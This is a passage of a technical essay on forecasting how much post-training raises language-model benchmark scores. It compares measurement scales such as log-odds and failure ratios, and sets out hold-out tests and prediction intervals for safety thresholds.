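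On the harder MATH problems, they compared their model with one of 4 billion parameters trained on the same data. The larger model had higher base scores, but RL did not raise them by more points. They conclude that size improves the base model without making RL much more effective. That conclusion depends on the unit. If RL took a small model from 5% to 15% and a large one from 10% to 20%, both would gain 10 points, but the large model would have a smaller log-odds shift (0.81 versus 1.21) and a slightly better failure ratio (0.889 versus 0.895).

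Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pre-training had a larger effect than quadrupling the model's size, and substantially increased the points gained from RL. Qi and colleagues also found that models gained more from RL when they had seen more mathematics beforehand. When the models had seen none, RL sometimes made majority-vote accuracy and pass@16 worse than SFT alone. Developers often save their best mathematical data for the end of a run, so a gap measured on a mid-run checkpoint may underestimate the gap for a checkpoint saved after that data is added.

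Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to study the same question with more control. They trained language models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning about chess puzzles, and then applied RL with a reward for solving a puzzle completely. They varied pre-training and RL compute across 36 combinations and fitted

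R = f(loss) + s × [log₁₀(C) − log₁₀(C₀)].

R is the share of puzzles the model solves at the first attempt, C is the compute spent on RL, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The first term is the score after C₀ of RL compute, and they predicted it from pre-training loss. The slope s is the number of points each tenfold increase in RL compute adds, and they predicted it from model size and the number of pre-training tokens.

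Pre-training loss predicted the final score very well, and more RL made the relationship tighter. The magnitude of the rank correlation rose from 0.93 at 10^16 operations of RL to 0.99 at 10^20. Loss was a weaker predictor of the score after SFT but before any RL. This finding still holds when the scale changes, but it concerns the final score, not the gap. A forecaster with enough earlier runs could predict post-trained scores directly from loss, without estimating the gap.

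The slope rose with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens (a correlation of 0.84), so a checkpoint pre-trained on more tokens gained more points from the same increase in RL compute. Easy puzzles were the exception, because strong models were close to solving all of them and their slopes flattened.

A constant effect in log-odds could produce both patterns, because it adds the most percentage points near 50% accuracy and very few near 0% or 100%. The published slopes are in points, so it is unknown whether this explains the whole increase. The finding that RL helps later checkpoints more is therefore well supported when the gap is measured in points, but it may not hold in log-odds.

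Chess is far from the tests developers care about, so Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens and finished each with a short period of falling learning rate, so that no checkpoint was at a disadvantage for being taken mid-run. On 500 held-out problems, lower loss again predicted higher scores after RL, and the slope rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the token count. Both experiments measure the gain from RL relative to the fine-tuned model, so it excludes whatever SFT had added.

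### More post-training, a larger gap

A gap is only meaningful for a stated amount of post-training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how scores rise during RL. For one model and one set of training data, they fitted

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (M/C)^B].

R₀ is the score before RL, A is the score the run would approach with unlimited compute, M is the compute at which the run has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how sharply the score rises. The scores come from 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the training set, with 16 attempts at each.

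In their longest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, the fitted values were A = 0.645 and B = 1.70. They obtained these from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and then trained for another 50,000, and the score closely followed the predicted curve. With B = 1.70, the share of the eventual gain depends on RL compute as follows:

| RL compute | Share of the eventual gain |
|---|---|
| A quarter of M | 9% |
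| Half of M | 24% |
| M | 50% |
| Twice M | 76% |
| Four times M | 91% |

A reference pair from a run that stopped at half of M would show only about a quarter of the gap that a long run produces.

The formula also has a link to one of the scales. Writing q for the share of the eventual gain, it rearranges to

(A − R) / (A − R₀) = 1 − q.

The left side is a failure ratio with A as the ceiling. If two checkpoints had the same A, B and M and received the same amount of RL, they would have the same ratio. Khatri and colleagues fitted each curve to a single model, so they don't claim that checkpoints share these values, and the evidence is against a shared A. A much larger model reached a far higher ceiling under the same recipe. In the chess experiments, the only model size with enough data to estimate a ceiling had higher ceilings after longer pre-training. A forecaster who kept A fixed would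 therefore underestimate later checkpoints.

The training recipe can change the gap as much as the amount of compute does. In an early version of their method, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. This increase of nine points, or 0.37 logits, is about as large as the whole effect of RL in the *EvoLM* table. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since three repeated runs of the final method differed by at most 0.015 in A. The same precision change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place, so its effect can't simply be added to theirs. Allowing longer answers during training, up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, slowed early progress but raised the ceiling.

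More post-training doesn't raise every score. When Qi and colleagues repeated RL on the same problems, single-attempt accuracy peaked after about 8 to 16 passes, while pass@16 fell sharply after the fourth pass. They also found that RL adds less after a long SFT stage, presumably because SFT has already made some of the same improvements. A report of the gap from RL alone therefore needs to describe the SFT that came before it.

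### Agreement on single problems

Two models can have similar average gaps even if post-training fixed different problems in each. Duan measured how much these sets of problems overlap, using problems that a base model solved in 1 to 25 of 256 attempts. The gain on each problem is the pass rate after post-training minus the pass rate before, in percentage points.

Any single run is partly a matter of chance, so Duan first estimated how predictable the gains are. The method splits the runs into two halves, averages the gains in each half, and calculates the correlation r between the halves across problems. With an even number of runs, the reliability of the average over all of them is

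R = 2r / (1 + r),

and no prediction made before training should correlate with that average by more than √R. Duan calls this the noise ceiling. For the Qwen base model, eight independent runs gave a ceiling of 0.90, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68 between halves. For the other base model, a small model that DeepSeek had trained on worked reasoning, five independent runs gave 0.89. Different teams had produced these runs with different data and methods, and they still tended to improve the same problems.

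The agreement did not extend across base models. On 152 problems that both base models solved sometimes but no more than half of the time, the average gains for the two models correlated at only 0.25. An LLM's labels for topic, number of steps and other problem features explained just 2% of the predictable variation, so the gain depends on how a particular base model handles a problem.

The best predictor of a new run's gains was an existing post-trained checkpoint from a different team, with a correlation of 0.52 on the DeepSeek model and 0.34 on the Qwen model. The best signal from the base model alone had correlations of 0.36 and 0.17. A developer with an earlier post-trained version of the same base model can therefore learn more about a new run's gains from it than from further analysis of the base model. For a checkpoint in the middle of a run, the closest equivalent would be an earlier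 checkpoint that has already gone through post-training. Nobody has shown how far along a training run the correlation holds.

These correlations could change on another scale. A problem that goes from 1 success in 256 attempts to a 5% pass rate gains 4.6 points, or 2.6 logits. One that goes from 25 in 256 to 40% gains more in points (30) but less in logits (1.8). The agreement between runs on one base model would probably hold on another scale, because it was slightly stronger (0.93 and 0.96) when Duan used post-trained accuracy alone. There is no such check for the correlation of 0.25 between base models.

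Because of the low correlation, a gap borrowed from another model family may mislead a forecaster on small or specialised tests. On a large and varied test, differences in which problems improve may largely cancel out in the average. On fifty problems of one type, the borrowed gap could be wrong whichever scale the forecaster uses, because post-training helped one model solve those problems and not the other.

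## When no scale can make the gap constant

For some patterns of scores, no scale makes the gap constant, and a forecaster can check for these patterns before choosing a scale. Other patterns are so easy to fit that finding a scale with a constant gap means very little.

### What the order of the scores rules out

A constant gap means that

g(a) = g(b) + d

for every checkpoint, where b and a are its scores before and after post-training, g is the scale, and d is always the same number. A usable scale is increasing, so a higher accuracy always has a higher position (for the failure ratio, after a change of sign). Whatever the shape of g, it follows that:

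- checkpoints with equal base scores have equal post-trained scores
- a checkpoint with a higher base score has a higher post-trained score
- post-training raises every checkpoint's score, lowers every one, or changes none of them.

Suppose post-training takes one checkpoint from 30% to 60% and another from 35% to 50%. The distance from 30% to 60% contains the whole distance from 35% to 50%, plus a stretch at each end:

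[g(60%) − g(30%)] − [g(50%) − g(35%)] = [g(60%) − g(50%)] + [g(35%) − g(30%)].

Both terms on the right are positive on any increasing scale, so the first checkpoint always has the larger gap. The argument is about true success rates, so both differences in score have to be larger than sampling error would explain. The reversal in *No Second Run* isn't such a case, because its two averages cover different benchmarks.

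The gap also can't be constant on any scale when post-training helps weak checkpoints and harms strong ones. In the earlier example, post-training that rescued 34% of failures and broke 10% of successes stopped helping at a base score of about 78%. A checkpoint at that score has a gap of zero on any scale, while one at 30% has a positive gap.

When scores break one of these rules, the forecaster needs to know more about each checkpoint than its base score. For example, if two checkpoints have the same base score but one was trained on more mathematics, a forecast could take that difference into account.

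### Differences that a change of scale can remove

Psychologists have faced the same problem in experiments on memory. They say that two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other, so a gap that varies between checkpoints is an interaction between post-training and the checkpoint. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined an experiment in which people forget more between 5 and 20 seconds under one condition than under another. The experiment measures the chance of a correct answer, and nobody knows the curve that relates this to the information in memory, so the result doesn't show that memories fade faster in that condition. Loftus drew four possible curves. Two of them preserved the difference in forgetting, one removed it and one reversed it.

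*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a 100 km drive. Going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14 minutes.

Loftus showed that an increasing change of scale can remove any interaction except a crossover. For two checkpoints, a crossover means that either their order reverses after post-training or post-training raises one score and lowers the other. These are the patterns that the ordering rules exclude.

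A forecaster who knows something about the shape of the scale can rule out more. Suppose one checkpoint goes from 10% to 40% and a later one from 30% to 65%. If each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before it, the later checkpoint has the larger gap on every such scale, because it gained more points from a higher start. The accuracy difference and the failure ratio meet this condition, but log-odds doesn't, because points become worth less as a score rises towards 50%. The later checkpoint has the smaller log-odds shift (1.47 against 1.79). Loftus notes that knowing only that a curve is S-shaped is no more help than knowing that it is increasing.

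Psychologists worry about removable interactions because they use test scores to learn about memory. A forecaster wants the post-trained score itself, and for them a removable interaction means that some scale would make the gap constant. Such a scale almost always exists, so learning that there is one is less encouraging than it sounds.

### Why one task and one recipe prove little

Suppose that post-trained accuracy is a continuous, increasing function f of base accuracy, and that f(x) is always greater than x. A scale with a constant gap has to satisfy

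g(f(x)) = g(x) + d.

This is Abel's functional equation, named after the mathematician Niels Henrik Abel, and under these conditions it always has an increasing solution. For example, if f takes 10% to 40%, 40% to 70% and 70% to 88%, we can build a scale with d = 1 as follows:

1. Put 10% at position 0 and 40% at position 1, and draw any continuous increasing curve between them.
2. Each score between 40% and 70% is the post-trained score for some base score between 10% and 40%. Put it one unit above that base score.
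3. Do the same for scores between 70% and 88%, and continue upwards. Scores below 10% go one unit below their post-trained scores.

The gap is now exactly 1 at every base score. Step 1 works with any increasing curve, so there are infinitely many such scales. *On functional equations leading to exact solutions for standing internal waves* (2014) proves a version of this result for a physics problem, where each starting curve extends to exactly one continuous solution. The construction fails if post-training leaves some score unchanged, because the steps never get past that score.

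Sometimes the scale has a simple formula. In the example with rescue and breakage, the failure ratio is constant below the crossing point if we treat that point, 77.5%, as the ceiling:

(0.775 − 0.40) / (0.775 − 0.10) = (0.775 − 0.511) / (0.775 − 0.30) = 0.556.

A forecaster who had seen only checkpoints below 70% could find this perfect fit and conclude that 77.5% was the highest reachable score. But a later base model could score 85%, and this post-training would lower its score.

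Real data are a few reference pairs rather than a whole curve, which makes a constant gap even easier to find. If higher base scores always go with higher post-trained scores, and post-training raises every score, joining the pairs with straight lines gives a suitable f, so some scale makes the gap exactly the same for every pair.

Such a fit has almost no predictive value. If post-training raises one checkpoint from 10% to 40% and another from 40% to 70%, the accuracy difference is constant at 30 points, which forecasts 55% for a new checkpoint that starts at 25%. A scale that places 25% a fifth of the way from 10% to 40%, and spaces the scores from 40% to 70% evenly, fits both pairs just as well but forecasts 46%. Other scales can give any forecast between 40% and 70%, the same range we would get by assuming only that post-training keeps the checkpoints in order.

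Choosing the scale before looking at the pairs avoids this problem. On the log-odds scale, one pair determines the gap, and a second can show that the gap isn't constant. If the forecaster also estimates a ceiling from the pairs, the fit requires two pairs and testing it requires a third.

Even among scales chosen in advance, a constant gap fits the data more easily on some than on others. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales*, asked how often, given three probabilities, a fourth exists that would make an effect constant. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, one exists two thirds of the time for differences, three quarters for ratios, and always for odds ratios. Log-odds also pass a standard significance test slightly more easily. Ding and VanderWeele caution that real probabilities may not be spread evenly. Still,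 log-odds can look more stable than differences partly for geometric reasons, so a forecaster shouldn't count all of that stability as evidence about post-training.

### Adding tasks and recipes

A claim about several tasks is easier to refute. Each task may have its own gap, but all of them have to use the same scale. Suppose post-training has these effects:

| Task | Lower base score | Higher base score |
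|---|---|---|
| A | 20% → 40% | 60% → 80% |
| B | 20% → 60% | 40% → 70% |

For either task alone, some scale makes the gap constant, but no increasing scale does so for both. On such a scale, 40% would be one A-gap above 20%, and 70% would be one B-gap above 40%, so 70% would be one A-gap plus one B-gap above 20%. But 60% would also be one B-gap above 20%, and 80% would be one A-gap above 60%, so 80% would be the same distance above 20% as 70% is. An increasing scale can't put 70% and 80% in the same position.

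Several post-training recipes, or several stages of one recipe, provide a similar test. The general theory is additive conjoint measurement, which R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964. It gives the conditions under which some change of scale can turn every entry in a table into the sum of a row effect and a column effect. For post-training, the rows are stages and the columns are checkpoints. On such a scale, each stage has the same gap at every checkpoint.

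One requirement is double cancellation. Loftus illustrates it with two invented three-by-three tables that differ in one number. Here they are with checkpoints and training stages as labels:

| | Early checkpoint | Middle checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 35% | 40% in one version, 55% in the other |
| After SFT | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| After SFT and RL | 50% | 70% | 90% |

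Suppose that a scale makes the entries additive. The table then gives two inequalities:

- The middle checkpoint after RL (70%) beats the late one after SFT (65%), so RL + middle > SFT + late.
- The early checkpoint after SFT (45%) beats the middle base model (35%), so SFT + early > base + middle.

Adding them and cancelling "SFT" and "middle", which appear on both sides, leaves

RL + early > base + late.

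The early checkpoint after RL, which scores 50%, must therefore score higher than the late base model, as it does if the late base model scores 40%. One scale that then works places the eight different scores in the table, from 10% to 90%, at positions 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9. On this scale, SFT adds 4 units at every checkpoint and RL adds 2 more.

If the late base model scores 55%, the condition fails and no scale can make both gaps constant. Checking the ordering rules would not have revealed this, because every row and column is still in the same order. A forecaster who looked only at SFT, or only at the whole of post-training, could still find a scale that makes that one gap constant.

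A larger table contains one of these tests for each choice of three rows and three columns, so a table with four stages and five checkpoints contains 4 × 10 = 40. If the true scores fail any one of them, no scale can make every stage's gap constant.

The Rasch model is a special case of the same theory, with models as rows and test items as columns. *Fundamental Measurement* explains that the cancellation condition holds if the Rasch model fits. Item-level results can therefore test whether ability and difficulty are additive on the log-odds scale.

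### The same problem in school testing

Education researchers have long disagreed about whether gaps between groups of pupils grow during school. The US No Child Left Behind law judged schools by the share of pupils who reached a "proficient" score. Andrew Ho (2008) criticised this measure in *The problem with “proficiency”* because the gap between two groups' pass rates depends on the pass mark.

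Suppose two groups have bell-shaped scores with averages half a standard deviation apart, and both groups improve by half a standard deviation. The table shows the gap in pass rates for pass marks one standard deviation below and above the midpoint of the two starting averages:

| Pass mark | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 points | 7 points |
| High | 12 points | 17 points |

The same improvement shrinks the gap under one standard and widens it under the other. In education, *The Dependence of Growth-Model Results on Proficiency Cut Scores* found that the choice of pass mark could change the share of pupils counted as on track by more than 20 percentage points and reverse decisions about more than 40% of schools.

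AI benchmarks have pass marks too. A programming benchmark might count a solution as correct only if it passes every hidden test, or it might accept one that passes most of them. The benefit of post-training could then appear to grow from one checkpoint to the next under the strict rule and shrink under the lenient one.

Using the full test score removes the pass mark but not the choice of scale. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, studied the gap in reading scores between Black and white children in two American surveys. They searched for order-preserving scales that would make the gap grow as little or as much as possible. The gaps below are in standard deviations:

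| Survey and scale | Kindergarten | Third grade | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNLSY, published scale | 0.25 | 0.61 | +0.36 |
| CNLSY, least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.18 |
| CNLSY, most growth | 0.12 | 0.64 | +0.52 |
| ECLS-K, published scale | 0.40 | about 0.75 | about +0.35 |
| ECLS-K, least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 | +0.05 |
| ECLS-K, most growth | 0.11 | 0.73 | +0.62 |

The extreme scales for CNLSY are close to step functions, with one or two large jumps, and Bond and Lang consider them implausible. Those for ECLS-K are smooth curves, but they still allow anything from almost no growth to nearly twice the published figure.

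To narrow the range, they looked for scales on which earlier scores best predicted later ones. In CNLSY, they chose the scales that maximised the correlation between a vocabulary test at age three and the reading test in kindergarten. The correlation rose only from 0.32 to 0.35, but instead of growing, the gap now fell by about 0.05 between kindergarten and third grade. This may be partly because about 18% of the third-graders scored above every kindergartner, in a range that the fit had not covered. A forecaster who chooses a scale by its fit to early checkpoints faces the same risk, since later, stronger checkpoints may also score above the range of the fit.

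In item response theory, as with the ECI, a stretched ability scale can fit the answers equally well, so the theory doesn't settle which scale to use. Bond and Lang report that most psychometricians accept this, although belief in equal units is more common for the Rasch scale.

Bond and Lang later addressed this by taking the scale from outside the test. In *The Black–White Education Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7* (2018), they valued each score in each grade at the average education that children with that score eventually completed. After correcting for measurement error, they found no racial component in how the gap changed over the first eight years of school.

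For language models, a scaling curve fitted to base models can play the same role. If their log-odds rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, a forecaster can adopt the log-odds scale before seeing any post-trained scores. If post-training then raises one model from 10% to 40%, a constant gap on that scale predicts that a base model that scores 30% will reach 72%. If it reaches 60%, the gap is not constant in log-odds. Without the curve, the forecaster could have switched to accuracy differences and called the gap constant, because both models gained 30 percentage points.

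### Using ranks instead

Comparing ranks can also mislead, even though ranks don't change when the scale does. A common method in education is the percentile-percentile curve, which plots where each score falls in one group's distribution against where it falls in the other's. In an example from Bond and Lang, two Black pupils have mastered zero and two skills, and two white pupils one and two. A year later, each pupil has mastered one more skill. The curve is the same in both years, which suggests that the gap has not changed. But depending on how much each skill is worth, the gap could have risen from zero to 1.15 standard deviations or fallen from 1.15 to zero.

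Ranking attempts instead of pupils leads back to a familiar scale when answers are simply right or wrong. Suppose we compare a random post-trained attempt with a random base attempt, and count a tie as half a win. The post-trained model's share of wins is

a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½ + ½(a − b).

This is another form of the accuracy difference. Leaderboard rank has a different weakness, because the number of places a model gains depends on how many other models have similar scores.

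Ranks are more useful for setting limits on a forecast. Suppose that earlier checkpoints went from 10% to 40%, from 30% to 62% and from 50% to 75% with the same post-training. If later checkpoints keep the same order, the forecasts for new ones are:

| New base score | Post-trained score | Above a 65% threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Between 40% and 62% | No |
| 35% | Between 62% and 75% | Unclear |
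| 55% | Above 75% | Yes |

These forecasts don't depend on a choice of scale, and in two of the three cases they are precise enough for the forecaster to decide whether a safety measure should apply. For the checkpoint at 35%, the forecaster needs either another reference pair with a base score close to 35% or a scale that other evidence supports.

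## Comparing the scales on paired scores and applying the chosen one

The order of earlier checkpoints can place a new checkpoint within a range, but a narrower forecast requires a scale. A forecaster with several reference pairs can choose a scale by setting aside known post-trained scores and checking which scale predicts them best.

### Holding out one checkpoint at a time

1. List the candidate scales, with the chance level and ceiling each will use, before looking at the post-trained scores.
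2. Set one reference pair aside.
3. Average the gap over the remaining pairs on each scale. For the two ratios, average the logarithms, which gives the geometric mean.
4. Add the average gap to the base score of the held-out checkpoint, convert the result to accuracy, and subtract the observed post-trained score.
5. Repeat for every pair, and compare the errors in accuracy points.

Forecast errors in accuracy points can be compared across scales, and they are in the same unit as the threshold that the forecast has to meet. Skipping the forecasts and picking the scale on which the gaps vary least doesn't work, because a spread of 4.6 accuracy points and a spread of 0.06 logits have no common unit. Dividing each spread by the average gap doesn't make them comparable. For example, failure ratios of 0.95 and 0.90 differ by about 5%, while the normalised gains for the same results, 0.05 and 0.10,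 differ by a factor of two.

Suppose post-training raised three checkpoints' scores from 10% to 40%, from 20% to 58% and from 40% to 78%. The forecaster holds out a fourth checkpoint, whose score rose from 60% to 90%.

| Scale | Average gap over three pairs | Forecast for the fourth | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 35.3 points | 95% | 90% |
| Success ratio | 2.83 | 170% | 90% |
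| Failure ratio | 0.504 | 80% | 90% |
| Log-odds shift | 1.72 logits | 89% | 90% |

A forecaster with no scale at all could have repeated the post-trained score of the nearest checkpoint, 78%. The failure ratio barely improves on that. Holding out each of the other checkpoints in turn gives these errors, in accuracy points:

| Held-out pair | Difference | Success ratio | Failure ratio | Log-odds shift |
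|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% → 40% | +5.3 | −19.6 | +27.3 | −1.6 |
| 20% → 58% | −5.3 | −12.6 | +10.5 | +1.0 |
| 40% → 78% | −5.3 | +25.7 | −4.6 | +1.6 |
| 60% → 90% | +5.3 | +79.7 | −10.2 | −0.6 |
| Average size | 5.3 | 34.4 | 13.1 | 1.2 |

These numbers are invented to illustrate the method, and they are not evidence about real post-training. The shifts all lie between 1.67 and 1.79 logits, so log-odds was certain to rank first.

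The failure ratio overpredicts for the weak checkpoints and underpredicts for the strong ones, and the success ratio does the opposite. Random noise would not usually produce a trend like that, so it suggests that the scale has the wrong shape. Capping the success ratio's forecasts at 100% would cut its average error to 16 points, still the worst of the four, but would also hide how badly the scale fails.

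The last row deserves the most weight, because a new checkpoint is usually stronger than all the earlier ones. Holding out a checkpoint from the middle of a run only tests whether the scale works between known points. Even that test is weak if the checkpoints are close together, because the held-out checkpoint is nearly identical to the ones on either side. A better test for a long run is to hold out a checkpoint and all later ones.

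### Holding out a task

If the new checkpoint's test has no reference pair, the forecaster has to hold out whole tasks to measure how well the gap on other tasks predicts the gap on a new one.

Suppose post-training raised a checkpoint's score on a second task from 30% to 51%. The average log-odds shift from the three pairs above gives a forecast of 71%, 20 points too high. The difference and the failure ratio both give 65%, and the success ratio gives 85%.

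Now suppose that the log-odds of base models rise by 1.5 logits per tenfold increase in compute on the first task, but by only 0.75 on the second. Dividing the shift by the slope gives the compute multiple:

10^(1.72 / 1.5) = 14.

On the second task, a 14× multiple adds 0.75 × log₁₀(14) = 0.86 logits, which raises the score from 30% to 50%. The estimate from the shared multiple is off by one percentage point.

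This example is also built to give that result. If the second task's slope had been 3 instead of 0.75, the same multiple would have forecast 93%, and the plain log-odds shift would have been much closer to the observed 51%. Within one task, the multiple and the shift would have given the same forecast because the slope cancels, so only a comparison across tasks can distinguish them. Published multiples for reasoning training vary widely, which is a reason to run this test before using one of them.

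### Noise in the base score

Researchers often plot the gap against the base score to see whether weak checkpoints gain more. That plot can show a trend that doesn't exist, because the base score is on both axes. If luck makes a checkpoint's base score too high, the checkpoint looks stronger and its gap looks smaller.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the measurement error in base scores and τ the standard deviation of the true base scores. If the true accuracy difference is the same for every checkpoint and the errors are independent, the expected slope of the measured gap against the measured base score is

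−σ² / (σ² + τ²).

On a 1,000-item test with scores near 50%, the sampling error σ is about 1.6 points. Suppose the true base scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and the true gap is 19 points for every checkpoint. The slope of the measured gap against the measured base score is then −0.39, so a checkpoint with a base score five points higher will seem to gain about two points less. A constant failure ratio of 0.61 would produce almost exactly the same trend, so a forecaster could adopt the wrong scale.

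Measuring the base score twice prevents the false slope. One measurement places the checkpoint on the horizontal axis and the other is used to calculate the gap, so a lucky result in one doesn't affect the other. Splitting the test items into two halves provides both measurements without extra runs. Using checkpoints with a wider range of true base scores also reduces the false slope. If those scores had a standard deviation of 15 points instead of 2, the slope would be only −0.01. Errors that all checkpoints share, such as those from an unusually easy set of items, don't create a false slope.

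Noise causes a related error when developers choose which checkpoint to forecast. The highest base score in a group is probably due partly to luck, so the forecast for that checkpoint will be too high unless the developer scores it again on new items.

### Why a significance test is a poor judge

Another common approach is to test, on each scale, whether the gaps differ by more than chance would explain, and to keep the scales that pass. But these tests are more sensitive on some scales than on others.

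Suppose post-training raises one checkpoint's score from 3% to 12% and another's from 40% to 62%, and each score is measured on an independent set of 200 items.

| | Accuracy difference | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint | 9 points | 1.48 |
| Second checkpoint | 22 points | 0.90 |
| Disagreement, in standard errors | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Constant by the usual test? | No | Yes |
| Forecast for the second, from the first | 49% | 75% |
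| Error | −13 points | +13 points |

The test rejects a constant difference but not a constant log-odds shift, although the two scales forecast the second checkpoint equally badly. The log-odds shift passes because a score of 3% on 200 items is very imprecise in log-odds. A scale can therefore pass such a test just because the data are too noisy to refute it. Comparing forecast errors avoids favoring a scale because its estimates are imprecise.

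### Scales too similar to separate

A hold-out comparison needs checkpoints with well-separated base scores. Even then, it can't distinguish scales that have nearly the same shape. In the first example, the forecast for the held-out checkpoint is 90.1% on the probit scale and 89.4% on the log-odds scale. This 0.7-point difference is smaller than the observed score's standard error of 0.9 points on 1,000 items, so the result gives no reason to prefer either scale. For a forecast in the same range, the choice between them hardly matters.

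Even quite different scales can have similar errors on real data. For the five *EvoLM* models of Qi and colleagues, scored before and after RL, the procedure gives average errors of 0.8 points for the difference, 0.9 for the log-odds shift, 1.0 for the failure ratio and 1.2 for the success ratio (new calculations). These averages differ by less than the sampling error of a single gap, so their ranking means little.

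The most useful of the five is the model that scored 22.0% before RL, because the other four all scored between 11% and 14%. RL took it to 27.8%. The other four models forecast:

| Scale | Forecast | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 27.3% | −0.6 |
| Failure ratio | 26.7% | −1.1 |
| Log-odds shift | 29.8% | +2.0 |
| Success ratio | 31.2% | +3.4 |

The success ratio's error is larger than sampling noise would easily explain, and the log-odds error is borderline. This is some evidence against applying a success ratio from weak models to stronger ones. But it comes from a single model, which differs in size from three of the other four, so the result could reflect how RL works on larger models.

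Trying many scales on few pairs raises the chance that one of them fits well by luck. A forecaster who tests ten scales on four pairs should hold out a fifth pair to check the best-fitting scale.

### Whether differences are inherently less stable

If one scale were generally more stable than the others, a forecaster with few pairs could start from it. Medical researchers have argued that the difference is generally the least stable scale. Surveys of meta-analyses, which combine many trials of one treatment, found that tests reject a constant difference more often than a constant ratio or odds ratio.

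Ding and VanderWeele considered that evidence unsatisfactory because the tests were not equally sensitive. They cited an argument by Poole and colleagues that rejection rates can differ between scales even when a treatment has no effect in one of two groups. In that case the effect varies between the groups on every scale, arguably to the same degree.

They intended their geometric argument as better evidence. Besides counting how often a constant effect is possible, they calculated what share of all possible sets of four observed proportions would pass a standard test of constancy. With 100 people in each group, the shares are 21.4% for the difference, 24.6% for the ratio and 25.3% for the odds ratio. With 10,000 people, they fall to 2.2%, 2.4% and 2.5%. The order is the same at both sample sizes, but the differences between the scales are small.

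The odds ratio's advantage also depends on allowing very high probabilities. Without a cap, any three probabilities have a fourth that keeps the odds ratio constant. If none of the four may exceed 90%, a fourth exists in only 85% of cases. If none may exceed 10%, it exists in 75%, the same as for the success ratio. So on a hard benchmark where every score is low, this advantage is no reason to prefer log-odds to a success ratio.

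Wang (2022) raises the main objection in *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations*, arguing that the calculation confuses being independent of the baseline with being constant across groups. With a baseline of 50%, a difference can only lie between −50 and +50 points and a ratio only between 0 and 2, while an odds ratio can take any value. The odds ratio is therefore independent of the baseline, in the sense that knowing one places no limit on the other, but it can still vary from one group to the next.

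The apparent advantage arises because people describe each group by its baseline. Wang considers describing it by the odds product instead, which for language models would be the base odds multiplied by the post-trained odds. When the odds product is 1, the two scores add up to 100%, and the difference can be anything from −100 to +100 points. The same range is possible at every other value of the odds product, so the difference is independent of it. Wang also constructs a deliberately artificial quantity that makes the ratio look more stable than the odds ratio. Which scale looks more stable therefore depends on the quantity used to describe each group, and nobody knows which quantity matches the underlying process.

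Wang, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2022), in *Rejoinder to discussions on "Instrumental variable estimation of the causal hazard ratio"*, used the same argument against critics who expected differences to vary more because a baseline of 95% leaves little room above it. They replied that the limit is real but has no bearing on how likely the difference is to stay constant.

Wang's objection seems right but incomplete, because forecasters have one reason to care about the baseline: they start from the base score. A scale that is independent of the baseline, such as log-odds, has the practical advantage of never giving an impossible forecast. But a possible forecast, such as 89%, can still be wrong, so the evidence for a scale has to come from the paired scores.

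### From an average gap to an interval

The best reference pairs for the forecast use the target test, the same scoring rule and inference budget, and the post-training recipe that the new checkpoint will receive. They should come from the same run or a closely related model, with base scores both above and below the new checkpoint's if possible. A recent pair with a slightly different base score is usually better than an old pair with a matching base score, because post-training recipes improve over time.

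An average gap can mislead even when it is accurate. Llewelyn (2023), in *Clinical dichotomania*, gives an example from a trial of a drug that protects the kidneys of people with diabetes. Within two years, 15.3% of untreated patients and 5.3% of those on the higher dose developed kidney disease, a difference of 10 points. For a patient with mild early signs, Llewelyn used fitted curves to estimate risks of 6.2% and 2.3%, a difference of 3.9 points. Llewelyn adds that the signs vary between measurements, so the uncertainty for one patient is wider than the confidence interval around the curve.

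A forecast for one checkpoint needs the same allowance. Let m be the number of reference pairs, d̄ their average gap on the chosen scale, and s the standard deviation of the gaps. If the gaps are roughly bell-shaped, a 95% interval for the new checkpoint's position after post-training is

g(x) + d̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/m).

Here t comes from Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The 1 under the square root accounts for the variation between individual checkpoints, and 1/m accounts for the uncertainty in the average. Many published intervals cover only the uncertainty in the average. Sampling error in the new base score needs no extra term if the reference scores were equally noisy, because s already includes it. The last step is to convert both ends of the interval to accuracy.

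Suppose four pairs have an average shift of 1.74 logits with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the new checkpoint has a base score of 50%. For four pairs, the two-sided 95% critical value of t is 3.18.

| | Range in logits | Range in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 1.74 | 85% |
| Uncertainty in the average only | 1.34 to 2.14 | 79% to 89% |
| Variation between checkpoints included | 0.85 to 2.63 | 70% to 93% |

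If the developer considers a post-trained score of 90% dangerous, the checkpoint would appear safe under the narrower range, but the wider range includes 90%. Only the upper end matters for a safety decision, so a one-sided 95% limit is also reasonable. That limit is 92% here, which is still above 90%.

Running the calculation backwards shows how early protective measures would have to start. The central forecast reaches 90% at a base score of 61%, but the upper end of the interval reaches 90% at a base score of 39%. The 22-point difference comes from not knowing how much the gap varies between checkpoints.

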